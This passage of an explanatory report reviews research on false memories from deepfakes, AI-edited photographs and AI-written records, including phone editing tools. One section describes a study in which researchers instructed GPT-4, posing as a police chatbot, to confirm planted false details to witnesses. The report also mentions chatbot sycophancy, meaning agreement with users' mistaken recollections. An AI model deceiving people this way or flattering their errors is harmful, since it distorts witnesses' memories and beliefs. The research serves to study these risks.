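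Studies of political deepfakes found much the same result. For *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), a first-year student quickly made political deepfakes with free or easily available tools, and 443 people encountered the same invented scandals as video, synthetic audio or text. The videos planted false memories and in some cases cut people's stated intention to vote for the politician by up to 20%, but they were not consistently more effective than text. The Journal's *People who watched deepfakes of Irish politicians formed false memories of interviews* describes a University College Cork study of more than 2,000 people. About 23% said they remembered a false story after seeing a deepfake, compared with 22% after reading it. Text reduced intention to vote for the politicians by 13%, compared with 4% for video.

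The review *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* cites two experiments, by Hwang and colleagues and by Lee and Shin, in which participants rated false messages as more vivid and credible when they came as deepfakes rather than text. In the Irish experiments, however, video was no better than text at producing false memories. Garry and Wade found something similar in 2005, when 45 words about a balloon ride worked at least as well as a faked photograph. Video can add little if a few sentences are enough to make people accept an event.

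That explanation would also account for the Warwick results. The students there had their own recent memories, so they had some doubts about an accusation alone, and the video could reduce those doubts. Readers of a news story about a film or a politician usually have no memory that contradicts it.

The results may also depend on how good the deepfakes were. Participants in the film experiment rated the clips between 50 and 72 out of 100 for how convincing they were. Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues note in *Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026) that video generators could by then produce footage that closely resembled real scenes. Better fakes might have a larger effect, but there is no strong reason to expect this if text already produces most of the effect.

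### The MIT experiment with AI-edited photographs

Most people are more likely to have an altered holiday picture on their phone than a deepfake of a politician. Phones and photo apps now offer generative editing, in which an AI model adds, removes or changes content in a picture, or turns it into a video. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab, working with Elizabeth Loftus, tested how such edits affect memory of the original picture. *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024) first reported the results as a preprint, and the version published in April 2025 gives the same main figures.

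The 200 participants were adults in the United States aged 20 to 73, who took part online.

1. The researchers told them that they would see some images and then "filtered" versions of them, and would give feedback on the filter.
2. Participants looked through 24 images in two minutes, or about five seconds for each. The images included a wedding, a runner, politicians shaking hands and a portrait of an astronaut.
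3. They played the video game Pac-Man for two minutes.
4. They looked through a second set of 24, which was different for each of four groups of about 50 people.
5. They answered one question about each original image, such as whether they remembered the bride smiling. A copy of the image appeared beside the question with the relevant part covered. They could agree, disagree or say they were unsure, and they rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

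For the second set, one group saw the originals again. Another saw a set in which the researchers had changed 12 of the 24 images with Photoshop's AI tools. The other two groups saw five-second videos that an AI video generator had made from either the originals or the partly edited set. The edits included adding a military vehicle, removing signs of melting ice, and changing a runner's ethnicity.

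The table shows how people answered the 12 questions about details the researchers had edited. The "unsure" column is what remains after subtracting the wrong and correct answers from the total.

| Second set | Wrong | Unsure | Correct | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 18.9% | 15.0% | 66.2% | 4.5 |
| AI videos of originals | 23.7% | 18.2% | 58.2% | 4.4 |
| Edited images | 31.4% | 14.7% | 53.9% | 5.0 |
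| AI videos of edited images | 38.7% | 17.5% | 43.8% | 5.4 |

The most often quoted result is that people who saw AI videos of edited images had 2.05 times the rate of false memories of people who saw the original images again. They averaged 4.6 wrong answers out of 12, compared with 2.3 for the original-image group. People who saw edited still images averaged 3.8. Based on the published averages and spreads, the true gap between the edited-still and original-image groups is probably between 6 and 19 percentage points.

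Most of the rise came from the editing, which added 12.5 points with still images and 15 with videos. Turning an image into a video added about five points if the image was unedited and seven if it was edited, but the researchers did not list either difference as reliable for wrong answers. They did list a reliable fall in correct answers, from 53.9% with edited images to 43.8% with videos made from them. So animation may well make an edit more harmful, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about editing.

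There is even less evidence that animating an unaltered picture distorts memory. The four groups gave similar numbers of wrong answers about the 12 images that the researchers had not altered, although two of the groups had seen those images as videos. This similarity also makes it unlikely that one group had better memories than another.

Nash and Wade, at Warwick, used hand-edited video to study false memory 15 years before Pataranutaporn and colleagues ran their experiment at MIT. The MIT team believed theirs was the first study of how manipulated video affects false memory. Their experiment was new because AI tools made the alterations, with little of the skilled work that earlier researchers had needed.

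### Confidence and the kinds of edit

People who saw AI videos of edited images were 1.19 times as confident in their wrong answers as people who saw the originals again, which the researchers call perhaps the most disconcerting part of the study. This result is less secure than the one for errors, because the overall test gave p = 0.035, which would not meet the stricter threshold of about 0.007 that the researchers used for some of their other tests. They do not list the smaller rise in confidence for edited still images, from 4.5 to 5.0, as reliable.

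Oddly, the ratings of confidence in errors also varied about twice as much in the two groups that saw unedited content as in the group that saw edited images. People who made no errors had nothing to rate, and there would have been more of them in the groups that saw unedited content. If the researchers entered these people as zeros, that alone would widen the spread and lower the average in those groups, and some or all of the apparent rise in confidence would come from the zeros.

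The researchers also compared edits to people, objects and surroundings. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers for each.

| What the edit changed | Original images | AI videos of originals | Edited images | AI videos of edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19.0% | 24.0% | 41.8% | 45.3% |
| Objects | 15.6% | 18.7% | 20.9% | 36.7% |
| Surroundings | 9.5% | 16.0% | 24.8% | 33.3% |

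Edits to people produced the most errors and the largest increase in percentage points. Pataranutaporn and colleagues say that edits to surroundings had the largest relative effect, at 2.2 times the error rate for the originals, though the averages they report work out to 3.5 times. Changing an object in a still image made little difference.

These rankings are weak evidence. The percentages are consistent with only three images of each type, so the result for "people" rests on edits to a woman's expression, a runner's ethnicity and one person's gender. Three different edits might have changed the order. The overall effect appeared in everyday, news and documentary pictures, with four edited images of each kind, although the difference between groups was statistically weakest for the everyday pictures.

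Younger people made slightly more errors, about a third of an error more for every ten years younger they were. Neither familiarity with AI filters nor distrust of the media made a reliable difference.

### What the MIT comparison can show

The images came from strangers' lives or from the news, and participants had looked at each for about five seconds. Many may never have noticed whether the bride was smiling. For them, the edited picture filled a gap in memory, which is easier than replacing a memory. Someone who was at the wedding would also remember the speeches, the weather and how the bride seemed that day, and could use those memories to reject the altered picture.

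The delay was equally unlike real life. The whole procedure took minutes, so nobody knows whether the errors would have lasted until the next day. Over a longer period, a person might forget a picture they saw once, or might remember it but forget that it was the edited one. The researchers worry about the second outcome, but a test taken within minutes cannot show how often it happens.

Counting every wrong answer as a false memory is also too broad. Some questions were about things the researchers had added, and a person who agreed that they had seen a military vehicle may have had a false memory of it. Others were about things the researchers had removed. Someone who said they had not seen uniforms that were in the original had forgotten them or never taken them in, which is a different kind of error. Nearly one answer in five was wrong even among people who had seen the originals twice.

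People in the comparison group saw the correct details a second time just before the test, so the gap between them and the people who saw edited images combines the harm done by the edits with the benefit of a second look. If, for example, people who saw the originals only once would have got 25% of the questions wrong, then the second look prevented about six points of errors and the edited images caused about six. The experiment had no group that saw the originals only once, so the real split is unknown. The 1978 traffic-sign experiment has the same ambiguity because it compared students who read about the wrong sign with students who read about the right one.

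This comparison is still the right one for some practical purposes, such as deciding whether to keep an edited photograph or the original. The 12.5 points are an estimate of how much better a person would remember the scene after looking at the original instead of the edited version, not of how much the edited version would damage their memory compared with looking at no picture.

The experiment is also weak evidence about warning labels. The researchers marked the second set as "enhanced" in all four groups, including the one that saw unaltered originals. They observe that people made more errors despite the label, and argue that passive labels may not be enough. But no group saw the edited images unlabelled, so the experiment cannot show whether the label prevented any errors. The label was also too vague to be much use, since it did not indicate which images had changed, or how. Nash's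 torch-relay experiment is better evidence about labels, because some participants saw the fake with a note and others saw it without one.

### Later work and the coverage of October 2026

In October 2026 the MIT experiment was in the news again. *AI-Generated Content Can Plant Fake Memories, Researchers Say* (Yildirim, 2026) drew on a Washington Post interview with Pattie Maes, one of the MIT researchers. *Un experimento del MIT demuestra cómo la IA puede manipular lo que recordamos* (Montoro, 2026) described an experiment with 24 photographs and 200 people. Both accounts match the experiment published in 2025, so they should not count as a second result. Yildirim also reported that people who saw altered images were overly confident in their false recollections, a stronger claim than the published figures support.

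Pataranutaporn and colleagues called for studies with longer delays, repeated viewing, and people who edit their own pictures. Two projects published in 2026 came close to doing some of this, but neither measured false memories.

Wolf and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier experiment, split 100 participants into two groups. One group watched videos clearly marked as AI-generated, and the other watched videos made by people. Both groups then watched more videos made by people. Those who had started with the AI videos were more doubtful that the later ones were authentic and less confident in their judgments. So a label that protects people from a fake might also make them trust genuine recordings less, although the study did not test memory.

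For *I'm happy even though it's not real*, Wu, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people in Australia to each bring three personal photographs that mattered to them, taken about one, five and ten years earlier, and edit them with a generative AI tool. Participants could edit each picture to match what they remembered of the event and how they had felt, and to suit how they wanted to share the memory and how they might display the photograph. They cared more about whether the result felt right than about whether it was accurate. They found most changes to the surroundings acceptable, but not changes that affected a person's identity.

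The MIT figures give no reason to think that surroundings are safer to change, since altering the surroundings in still images raised errors from 9.5% to 24.8%. But the participants in Sydney knew exactly what they had altered and had attended the pictured events. Wu and colleagues interviewed them in the same 90-minute session, so the study could not show whether anyone later remembered the edited scene as the real one.

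## What the experiments predict for photo collections edited with AI

The 12 people in Sydney edited their photographs with a specialist AI model on a university laptop. By late 2026, the photo apps on ordinary phones could make many of the same changes, and some phones edited pictures before their owners saw them. Researchers have not yet followed a personal archive (the photos and videos a person or family keeps as a record of their life) through years of such editing, so predictions have to come from experiments designed for other purposes.

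### What phones and photo services do

Some edits happen as the owner takes the picture. On Google's Pixel 11 phones, on sale since August 2026, a mode called Magic Capture analyses about 400 frames in a typical session and picks out the well-timed ones. It can also crop and unblur them automatically, according to Zack (2026) in *7 can’t-miss updates from our Pixel 11 launch*. Auto Best Take, which came with the previous model, combines similar shots so that everyone in a group looks their best, according to Engadget's *Google's Pixel 10 'Camera Coach' uses AI*. Add Me merges pictures so that the photographer appears in the group too. These merged pictures have several originals, and there may be none that shows the group as it appears in the final picture.

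Owners can make other edits later. In Google Photos, they can circle a person and erase them, or type a description of a new background. *6 new things you can do with AI in Google Photos* (Marzan, 2025) gives the sample request "Remove Riley's sunglasses, open my eyes, make Engel smile and open her eyes." The app bases the edited faces on the owner's other pictures of the same people. It can also turn a photo into a short video. According to Google, the person in the photo may wave or smile, the clip may have sound, and adults can write their own instructions for the scene.

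Apple's photo app has tighter limits. For iOS 27, Apple (2026) announced a better version of Clean Up, which removes distractions, and two new tools. Extend adds scenery beyond the edge of the picture, and Spatial Reframing shows the scene as if the photographer had stood somewhere else. By late September, Bower (2026) had tried Clean Up and Extend on real photos for *Apple vs. Adobe*. According to *Apple's Camera Chief Thinks AI Can Give You Superpowers*, the app generates new content only in the background. It won't alter the main subject's face or remove the subject, and it extends a picture only once, by 25%.

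Google and Apple usually keep the original photo. According to Google's *Edit your photos*, an owner who taps "Save" can later undo the edit, while "Save as copy" creates a second picture and leaves the first unchanged. An iPhone owner can also restore a picture after using Extend, according to Beebom's *How to Use Extend Tool in iOS 27 Photos App on iPhone*. But unless the owner made a copy, they see only the edited version in the album.

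Most marks that identify an edit aren't visible in the picture itself. Apple engineers said in *Camera and Photo Technologies Group Lab* (2026) that the phone records the type of AI edit in the picture file's metadata. The Photos app shows this in a panel that opens when the user swipes up. Apple also announced an invisible watermark, SynthID, that software can detect. Google says that Google Photos displays similar records of how a picture was taken or edited. Its photo-to-video clips also have a visible watermark, according to Chrome Unboxed.

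### Changed details and invented events

Generative editing will probably distort people's memory of details far more often than it makes them remember whole events that never happened. This is one of the safest predictions because the misinformation effect, which mostly concerns details, has appeared across hundreds of studies, and people in the MIT experiment made more errors after seeing each edited picture for a few seconds. Planting a whole event took interviews over days or weeks, and only 22% of the people whose transcripts were pooled ended up with full or robust false memories.

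The detail experiments differ from real life mainly in that participants were remembering slides or strangers' photographs. People know their own pictures better, so they should make fewer errors, but some of the details also matter more. In the study by Wu and colleagues, one woman had a photograph from a trip that showed her in a friend's hat after the two had swapped. She had the AI replace it with her own hat, and said the result looked so real that years later she "might forget the little story about swapping hats".

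She worried about forgetting, which may be the more common result when an edit removes something. When she asked the AI to remove a crowd from another photograph, it also removed a pier she had used to recognize the place, and she was briefly unsure which of two places the picture showed. Seven of the 12 participants noticed that editing had removed some of the context. Deleting a landmark takes away a cue that might have brought back the rest of the day, even though it doesn't plant anything false.

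### A hundred edited pictures

Suppose a family has 2,000 photos and has changed one detail in 100 of them (5%). The table applies the MIT error rates to those 100 details.

| What a person looks at before being asked | Wrong answers out of 100 | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|
| The original pictures | 19 | – |
| The edited pictures | 31 | about 12 |
| AI videos made from the edited pictures | 39 | about 20 |

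The figure of 12 could easily be from 6 to 19, given the size of the MIT groups. The other 1,900 pictures should add few errors or none, because the MIT participants did about equally well on unaltered images whichever set they had seen. The extra errors are relative to someone who looks at the originals again, not someone who looks at no pictures.

Delay would probably raise the number in real life. In the 1978 traffic-sign research, wrong information distorted memory more when it came well after the slides. An edit to a ten-year-old picture should therefore be riskier than the same edit made on the day it was taken, when the owner still remembers the scene well. Wu and colleagues found that people requested slightly more changes to their ten-year-old photographs than to those from the previous year (48 compared with 40).

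Repeated viewing should also increase false memories. Participants in the MIT study saw each image at most twice, but a family may look at a favourite picture dozens of times, and repetition strengthens the misinformation effect. A single request can also change more than one detail. When a participant in Sydney asked the AI to open a car door, it moved the steering wheel to the other side of the car.

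A strong memory of the occasion would reduce the number of errors. If the owner firmly remembered half the changed details, and an edit never overrode a firm memory, there would be about six extra errors instead of 12. Knowing about the edits might help less. In Nash's experiments with protest pictures, obvious fakes had about 70% of the effect of convincing ones. At that rate, about eight of the 12 errors would remain, though his participants were estimating the size of a protest, not recalling something they had seen themselves.

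### What genuine photographs do to memory

The MIT images came from other people's lives. The best evidence on how photographs affect memories of things people did themselves comes from research with genuine pictures. In *Modifying Memory* (2013), St. Jacques and Schacter had people tour a museum and later look at photographs of exhibits they had visited and some they had not. The photographs improved memory for the real visits, but also led people to claim that they had stopped at exhibits they had seen only in the pictures. Both effects were stronger when the photographs brought the tour back more vividly.

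This is close to what happens when someone looks through an album containing an altered picture. The genuine pictures revive the day, and the person sees the false one while reliving it. But the false pictures in the study showed extra exhibits, which are easy to confuse with the real stops on a tour, and they did not contradict anything the visitors had seen.

Linda Henkel's *Photograph-Induced Memory Errors* (2011) found a similar error in people's memories of their own actions. People who saw photographs of completed actions became more likely to claim that they had performed those actions when they had not. The photographs did not need to show anyone performing the action, so an edited picture may mislead its owner about what they did even when they are not in it. However, the study tested only minor actions in a laboratory.

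Age also seems to matter. In *False Recollection Induced by Photographs*, Schacter, Koutstaal and colleagues (1997) showed younger and older adults a video of everyday events and later showed them photographs, some of which were of events not in the video. The older adults were especially likely to remember those events as part of the video. Older people are often the ones who show the family album to relatives and explain it, so their mistakes may spread.

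Albums can also cause forgetting without any edits. *Facilitation and Impairment of Event Memory Produced by Photograph Review* (Koutstaal, Schacter and colleagues, 1999) reports that looking at photographs of some events helped people recall them, but could make it harder to recall related events they did not review. If that applies to people as well as events, erasing a former partner from holiday pictures would make the partner harder to recall on later viewings. That is a guess, because the researchers left out whole events, not parts of a picture.

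Photographing something may weaken a person's memory of it, which could make them more prone to errors when they later see an edited version. In a 2014 museum study, Henkel found that people remembered objects less well after photographing them than after just looking at them, unless they had zoomed in on part of the object. Other researchers have found that taking photos can improve memory for what people see, so this is at most a small reason to expect more errors.

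### Seeing oneself, and hearing the story

The experiments make it fairly likely that an altered picture will be more persuasive to a person who appears in it. In the experiment with copied actions, the video that included the participant had the largest effect, and ten-year-olds developed more false memories of a balloon ride when they were in the photograph. But those participants had little reason to suspect a fake, while a phone owner who has just tapped "Add Me" knows how the picture was made.

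Add Me is less misleading than a faked photo of a balloon ride, because the photographer really was there. At worst, they may later remember standing in the row with everyone else. An added smile could matter more, since it may lead someone to conclude that they enjoyed a day when they were miserable. In the MIT experiment, edits to people caused the most errors, but participants did not appear in any of the pictures.

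People may also reject a false version of their own face. Wu and colleagues asked participants to rate how real each edited picture looked, with 3 meaning as real as the original and 5 meaning even more real. Edits to faces averaged 2.80, compared with 4.16 for edits to surroundings. Several Asian participants disliked the broad, white-toothed smiles the AI gave them. Google's tool uses other pictures of the same person, so its faces may be harder to reject.

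If so, people are least likely to notice changes to the background. Apple's rule against altering the main subject's face protects people's likenesses but doesn't cover background edits, which could distort their memory of where they were.

The evidence supports moderate confidence that a picture of a wholly invented event will seldom create a memory without a story or another person's word. In a 2005 experiment, a short description planted more false memories than a faked photograph did, and few of the siblings tested online without guided imagery falsely remembered the balloon ride. However, in research from 2009, doctored video alone often distorted beliefs or memories, though only of simple actions in a laboratory.

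Families often supply the stories behind photos. In 2026, a parent might make a joke picture of a toddler on an elephant. If a grandparent finds it in 2040 and says in good faith that it must be from the trip to Thailand, the child has both what looks like photographic proof and the word of a trusted relative, as in an implantation study. Generated clips with sound may supply part of the story themselves, but no experiment has tested that.

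### Belief comes first, especially for children and heirs

Most people misled by an edited picture will believe what it shows without remembering it. This prediction is about as safe as the one about details. In both the 2010 balloon experiment and the larger mall study, far more people believed in the false event than remembered it. Photo owners in 2026 may be less trusting than those participants, because they know that AI can fake a picture. People who had watched labelled AI videos also became more doubtful of genuine ones.

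The food experiments suggest that belief does more than memory to change behaviour. If so, someone who believes that their father came to their graduation, because he was edited into the group photograph, may judge him differently even without remembering him there. A false belief about a minor detail, such as a hat, may be harmless.

Edited pictures are most likely to mislead people who have no memory of the event to compare with the picture. In the balloon studies, 6-year-olds formed more false memories than 10-year-olds, and adults were easier to mislead about a ride at age 2 than about one at age 10. So a heavily edited album of someone's first years is especially risky, both while they are small and after they grow up. The evidence about very young children is less consistent, since seeing a virtual double made little difference to preschoolers.

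People who inherit an album have no memory of events photographed before they were born, so they can't check those pictures against their own past. They can't form a false memory of their grandparents' wedding, but they can be wrong about who attended or how happy the couple looked. The closest evidence is Nash's work on the royal wedding, where participants also had little knowledge of their own to compare with the picture. Convincing edits will very likely mislead heirs who don't know about them. Heirs may be able to ask an older relative, if one is still alive and hasn't been looking at the same edited album.

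Living relatives face the risk too. When someone edits their own photo in a shared Google Photos album and taps "Save", the album's other members see the edited version. Samantha Chan, one of the MIT researchers, says in MIT News that the worst case is when the user isn't aware of the change.

### People who edit their own pictures

People who edit their own photos know that the photos are no longer accurate, but this knowledge can protect them from false memories only while they remember making the edit. *AI has probably already faked one of your memories*, a popular explanation from BBC Science Focus, compares knowledge of a memory's source to a tag that can fade while the rest of the memory remains. In Johnson and Mitchell's account, people infer the source from the qualities of what comes to mind rather than reading a stored tag. Under either account, someone who added sunshine to a picture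 could later remember the sunshine but forget adding it.

Traces of mental effort help people recognize what they made up, which suggests that they will first forget the edits that took the least effort. An hour of cutting and pasting in Photoshop should leave a strong trace, and typing a request to an AI should leave a weaker one. An automatic edit leaves none, because the owner never decided to make it. This inference is reasonable, but researchers have not tested it by having people edit their own pictures and asking them a year later what they remember.

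The best-known case is an anecdote from the neuroscientist Tim Requarth in The World's *AI may be messing with our memories*. A friend of his made an AI video of himself climbing Mount Rushmore, and some time later had a faint sense of remembering the climb itself. Requarth suggests that because people may watch such a video many times after making it once, the memory of making it fades while the memory of the images grows stronger. He expects more confusion when the video is realistic or the event plausible.

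That mechanism fits the research on repetition and source monitoring, but the story is one man's faint impression, told second-hand. The friend does not seem to have believed he had climbed the mountain. If the impression was a memory at all, it was a nonbelieved one, like those that remained in a 2012 study after researchers told people their videos were fake.

Wu and colleagues provide better evidence about how people edit photos and what worries them about it, though not about what they later remember. Their 12 participants made 133 requests for changes. Only 10 were meant to bring the picture closer to what the person remembered, while 29 were meant to strengthen its mood and 22 to improve someone's appearance. Eight participants worried that convincing edits could alter their memories, and one said straight after editing that she felt her memory had already changed. This was her impression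 rather than a measured memory error, and the interviewers had asked about concerns, which may have prompted some of these answers.

Requests meant to correct a picture can also mislead the person who makes them. One woman remembered an unbearably hot day, but the photograph showed an overcast sky, so she added sunshine. She may well have been right about the heat, but the edited picture now seems to confirm that the day was sunny, which the original contradicted. If she forgets making the edit, she will treat the picture as independent evidence for the memory she edited it to match.

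Even when owners know that a photo was edited, they know only about the changes they noticed. Another participant asked for a tidier row of "Happy Birthday" balloons. The AI tidied them, but it also misspelled "Birthday" and altered parts of the background that she had not mentioned. She still preferred the new version because it looked more like what she had seen when she first opened the door.

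People probably forget that a photo had a small edit sooner than they forget the picture itself, because they keep seeing the picture and have little reason to think about the edit. Confidence in this is only moderate, and it should be even lower for striking edits, because an impossible scene reminds people that someone made it up.

### Comfort, care and pictures of the dead

One argument for editing is that removing a stranger from a photo changes little, because albums have never been neutral records. People smile for the camera, photograph birthdays more often than arguments, and throw away pictures they dislike. Koutstaal and Schacter's findings suggest that this selection also shapes memory.

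Editing can also help people remember. All 12 participants in Sydney said that they noticed new details or made new associations as they worked, often about things they had forgotten. The researchers had no record of the events, so they could not check whether these recollections were accurate. One participant placed a model of a two-storey house on a table in a photograph taken when he and his wife decided to build. He thought it might remind him of the decision if he ever had dementia. Another participant added a root and a flower to a photograph from a concert trip. They were clearly not part of the scene, but they reminded her of what the trip had meant.

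The argument is weaker when people treat generated content as a record. One woman had the AI extend a photo of a fishing trip to show the whole boat, saying she might otherwise forget what it looked like, but the AI invented the parts outside the original frame. Apple's Extend also fills in scenery the camera never recorded, though within tighter limits.

Eight of the 12 participants suggested using such edits to help people with memory difficulties. Wu and colleagues cite studies in which reminiscence therapy, which uses prompts to help people talk about their past, improved mood and quality of life, but those studies don't show that altering the pictures helps. In Schacter and Koutstaal's experiment, older adults were especially likely to falsely remember events they had seen only in photographs. Carers would therefore do better to repair faded pictures or add names and dates than to change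 faces, and Wu and colleagues recommend much the same.

Edits might also help someone reframe a bad experience. Therapists use imagery rescripting, in which a patient imagines a distressing memory going differently, for example with someone stepping in to protect them. The patient isn't meant to forget what happened. An edited picture could serve the same purpose while the patient knows it is edited, but the picture outlasts the session and other people may see it. The nearest evidence from edited media is the 2002 work in which children became less disruptive after watching videos of themselves with the bad behaviour cut out. It suggests that flattering footage can do some good, but not that patients would benefit from altered family photographs.

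Animated pictures of the dead raise the question most clearly. In 2021, the genealogy company MyHeritage introduced a tool that makes the faces in old photographs blink, turn and smile. Pageau reports in *Google brings photo to video feature to Google Photos* that Google later advertised its photo-to-video feature with the idea of "a cherished photo of your parent as a child smiling back at you". A grandchild who never met the person has no memory of them to distort, but may form an impression from the animation. The animation could distort a widow's memories of her husband, since the generated smile may be less like his than she first thinks.

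The MIT experiment gives little guidance on animated pictures of relatives, because its pictures showed strangers and it provides no good evidence that animating an unaltered picture distorts memory. Someone who lived with a person for 40 years has thousands of memories of how they moved, so any effect would probably be strongest for relatives who knew the person briefly or long ago, but confidence in that is low. A comforting effect is more plausible, because viewers can take comfort in a clip without mistaking it for a recording. A participant in Sydney said of an edited picture, "I'm happy even though it's not real".

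### Kept originals and marks on edited pictures

Keeping the original is the better remedy, but only if people look at it rather than leave it behind an "undo" button. In the example of the 100 edited pictures, the family would avoid the 12 extra errors by looking at the originals instead. A photo app could show both versions whenever an edited picture comes up, which would take the owner a few seconds. Wu and colleagues propose a visible edit history with side-by-side comparisons, and a prompt to confirm major changes to old pictures.

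Someone who learns the truth after looking at the edited version for ten years may still keep the false image in mind, as some people did in the 2012 video experiment. Seeing the original should still correct what they believe and, unlike a warning alone, gives them something accurate to remember. An original helps less with merged group shots, because the owner would need to see all the source photographs to know who was smiling when.

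Marking edited photos is a weaker remedy. A hidden watermark can't affect memory unless software detects it and alerts the viewer. Only people who think to open an information panel see its details, and those people already have doubts. Apple's panel shows the kind of edit, which is more useful than the vague "enhanced" label in the MIT experiment, but a viewer who reads "Clean Up" still doesn't know that the edit removed a pier.

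Prominent labels may not work either. Some people could not recall Nash's note about Photoshop, and his results don't make clear how much a warning helps. A label that names the missing object and appears beside the picture every time it is shown should work better, but researchers have not yet tested one on people's own photographs.

Google files a generated clip under the day the owner made it, not the date of the photograph. This separates the clip from the genuine pictures of the occasion and may help the owner remember that it was made later. But an heir who sees a clip of a smiling child dated 2026 may think it was recorded that year.

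A different approach is to mark genuine pictures. BGR's *Pixel 10 Phones Get A Camera Coach* reports that every photograph from those phones carries secure metadata about its origin and any AI enhancement. In August 2026, MacRumors' *iOS 27 Hints at 'Apple Reference Image' Photo Authentication* described signs of an iPhone mode that would prove a picture came from a physical camera sensor. The owner would have to choose this mode before taking the picture, so it seems better suited to journalists than to parents at a birthday party.

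All these records can also get separated from the picture, such as when someone prints it or photographs it on a screen. For the few pictures a family most wants to pass on, a note on the back of a print saying what the edit changed may last longer than the metadata.

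## Witnesses who read an AI-written record, 2024–2026

In the balloon and deepfake experiments, a few sentences of text misled people at least as well as a picture or video did. AI systems now write summaries, reports and transcripts of many events that people have seen for themselves, including work meetings, medical appointments and arrests. The people who use these records to judge what happened are often those who were there and want to refresh their memory.

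Experiments on witnesses who read AI-written records began in 2024. They measure the misinformation effect and are not implantation studies. Participants saw the event or read about it, and the wrong text changes only details, such as a road sign. Misleading questionnaires had the same effect in the 1970s, so it would be surprising if wrong text from an AI had none. The more useful questions are how often AI systems make mistakes that matter and what protects readers from those mistakes.

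### A chatbot that questions witnesses

The first experiment simulated a police interview. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security-camera film of an armed robbery at a shop. Participants could not pause it. The team included Elizabeth Loftus and several of the MIT researchers who ran the experiment with AI-edited photographs.

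After participants played a short game of Pac-Man, the researchers randomly assigned them to four groups of 50. One group received no questions before the memory test. Another filled in a survey of 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained false information. One was about a security camera outside the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot. The other two groups answered the same questions from what they believed was an AI police chatbot. In one of these groups the chatbot followed a fixed script, and in the other GPT-4 also commented on each answer.

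The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to treat the false details as true. When a participant accepted one, the chatbot confirmed it and explained why it mattered to the investigation. One participant doubted that any of the robbers had a tattoo, and the chatbot replied that this did not match its records and that a tattoo might have been hard to notice. None of the robbers had a tattoo, but the participant later reported seeing one.

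Everyone then answered 25 questions about the film on a scale from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes), and nearly everyone answered them again a week later. Chan and colleagues counted any answer above 4 on the five critical questions as a false memory.

| Before the first test | False details accepted the same day | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
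| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot with GPT-4's comments | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The percentages are shares of answers, although the paper sometimes describes them as shares of people. People who talked to the GPT-4 chatbot accepted an average of 1.82 of the five false details.

On the day of the experiment, the GPT-4 chatbot misled people more than the survey did. Judging from the published averages and spreads, the true difference is probably between 7 and 23 percentage points. This does not show that people are especially open to suggestion from an AI, because the survey mentioned each false detail once, while the chatbot mentioned it, confirmed it and often elaborated on it. Repetition in different forms strengthens the misinformation effect. The experiment did not include a survey with written feedback or a human interviewer with the same instructions, either of which might have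 misled people as much as the chatbot did.

The results after a week also have more than one possible explanation. Chan and colleagues suggest that false memories from a chatbot may be more durable, because their number stayed the same. The other explanation is that errors in the other groups rose toward the same level. Errors nearly doubled in the group that nobody had tried to mislead, perhaps because the first test had asked about tattoos and other things not in the film. After a week the GPT-4 group still made many more errors than that group, but the gap between it and the survey group had fallen to about eight points, which could be due to chance.

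The paper also reports that people were about twice as confident in their false memories after talking to the GPT-4 chatbot as they were without any questioning (1.02 compared with 0.475, on a scale up to 3). This is hard to accept because a false memory always scored at least 1 for confidence. The average could be as low as 0.475 only if people with no false memories were counted as zeros, which may also have happened in the experiment with AI-edited photographs.

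This chatbot was a worst case, because an ordinary assistant has no instructions to mislead a witness. A more likely problem is sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to agree with whatever the user says. A witness who wrongly remembers a car might then get the same kind of confirmation that the researchers scripted.

### A conversation compared with a summary

Many people read an AI's account of something without ever discussing it with the AI. *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) reports a second MIT experiment, which compared reading a summary with talking to a chatbot. All 180 participants read an article. Depending on which of five conditions they were in, they then read an honest summary of it, read a misleading summary, discussed it with an honest chatbot, discussed it with a misleading chatbot, or did none of these.

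The misleading summary increased false memories, and the misleading chatbot increased them significantly more. Pataranutaporn explained in Deccan Herald's *AI doesn't just lie, it can make you believe it* that misled participants also remembered less of the true information and were less sure of what they recalled correctly. A wrong record may therefore do some damage to memories of things it describes correctly or doesn't mention.

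The groups averaged only 36 people, and the participants were remembering an article, not something they had witnessed. PsyPost adds that the researchers tested memory immediately and that the subject had little personal relevance to the readers. These conditions should make people easier to mislead, since someone who has read two texts on the same subject within an hour can easily forget which one contained a given fact. The comparison between conversation and summary is more useful. It fits the earlier experiment, but it is again unclear whether the conversation itself matters or just the extra repetition.

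### Twenty summaries of a car accident

The researchers chose the errors in both MIT experiments. Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, first looked at the errors AI systems make without encouragement. They used two 25-second clips made with the video game Grand Theft Auto V, in which a red car approaches a junction, turns and hits a pedestrian, who gets up and walks over to the driver. One clip has a stop sign at the junction and the other a yield sign, as in the 1978 experiment with the red Datsun.

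The researchers gave each clip five times to OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 and five times to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They asked for a factual, neutral summary of at least 300 words, without speculation or invented facts. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), each of the 20 summaries contained seven to 21 mistakes.

| Problem | Share of the 20 summaries |
|---|---|
| Left out the collision | 95% |
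| Contained a less important inaccuracy | 90% |
| Contained a critical inaccuracy | 65% |
| Added something that was not in the clip | 60% |

On average, the summaries omitted 51.6% of the central details. Some contained extra vehicles and pedestrians, and one stated that the pedestrian had not entered the road.

These figures come from one prompt and two nearly identical animations, so they are not a general error rate for AI summaries. Flash-Lite was also a small, cheap model that was already old at the time of the study, and both companies have since released stronger models. A better model might well detect the collision. Still, the result shows that widely available systems could produce a long, fluent account of an accident that left out the collision.

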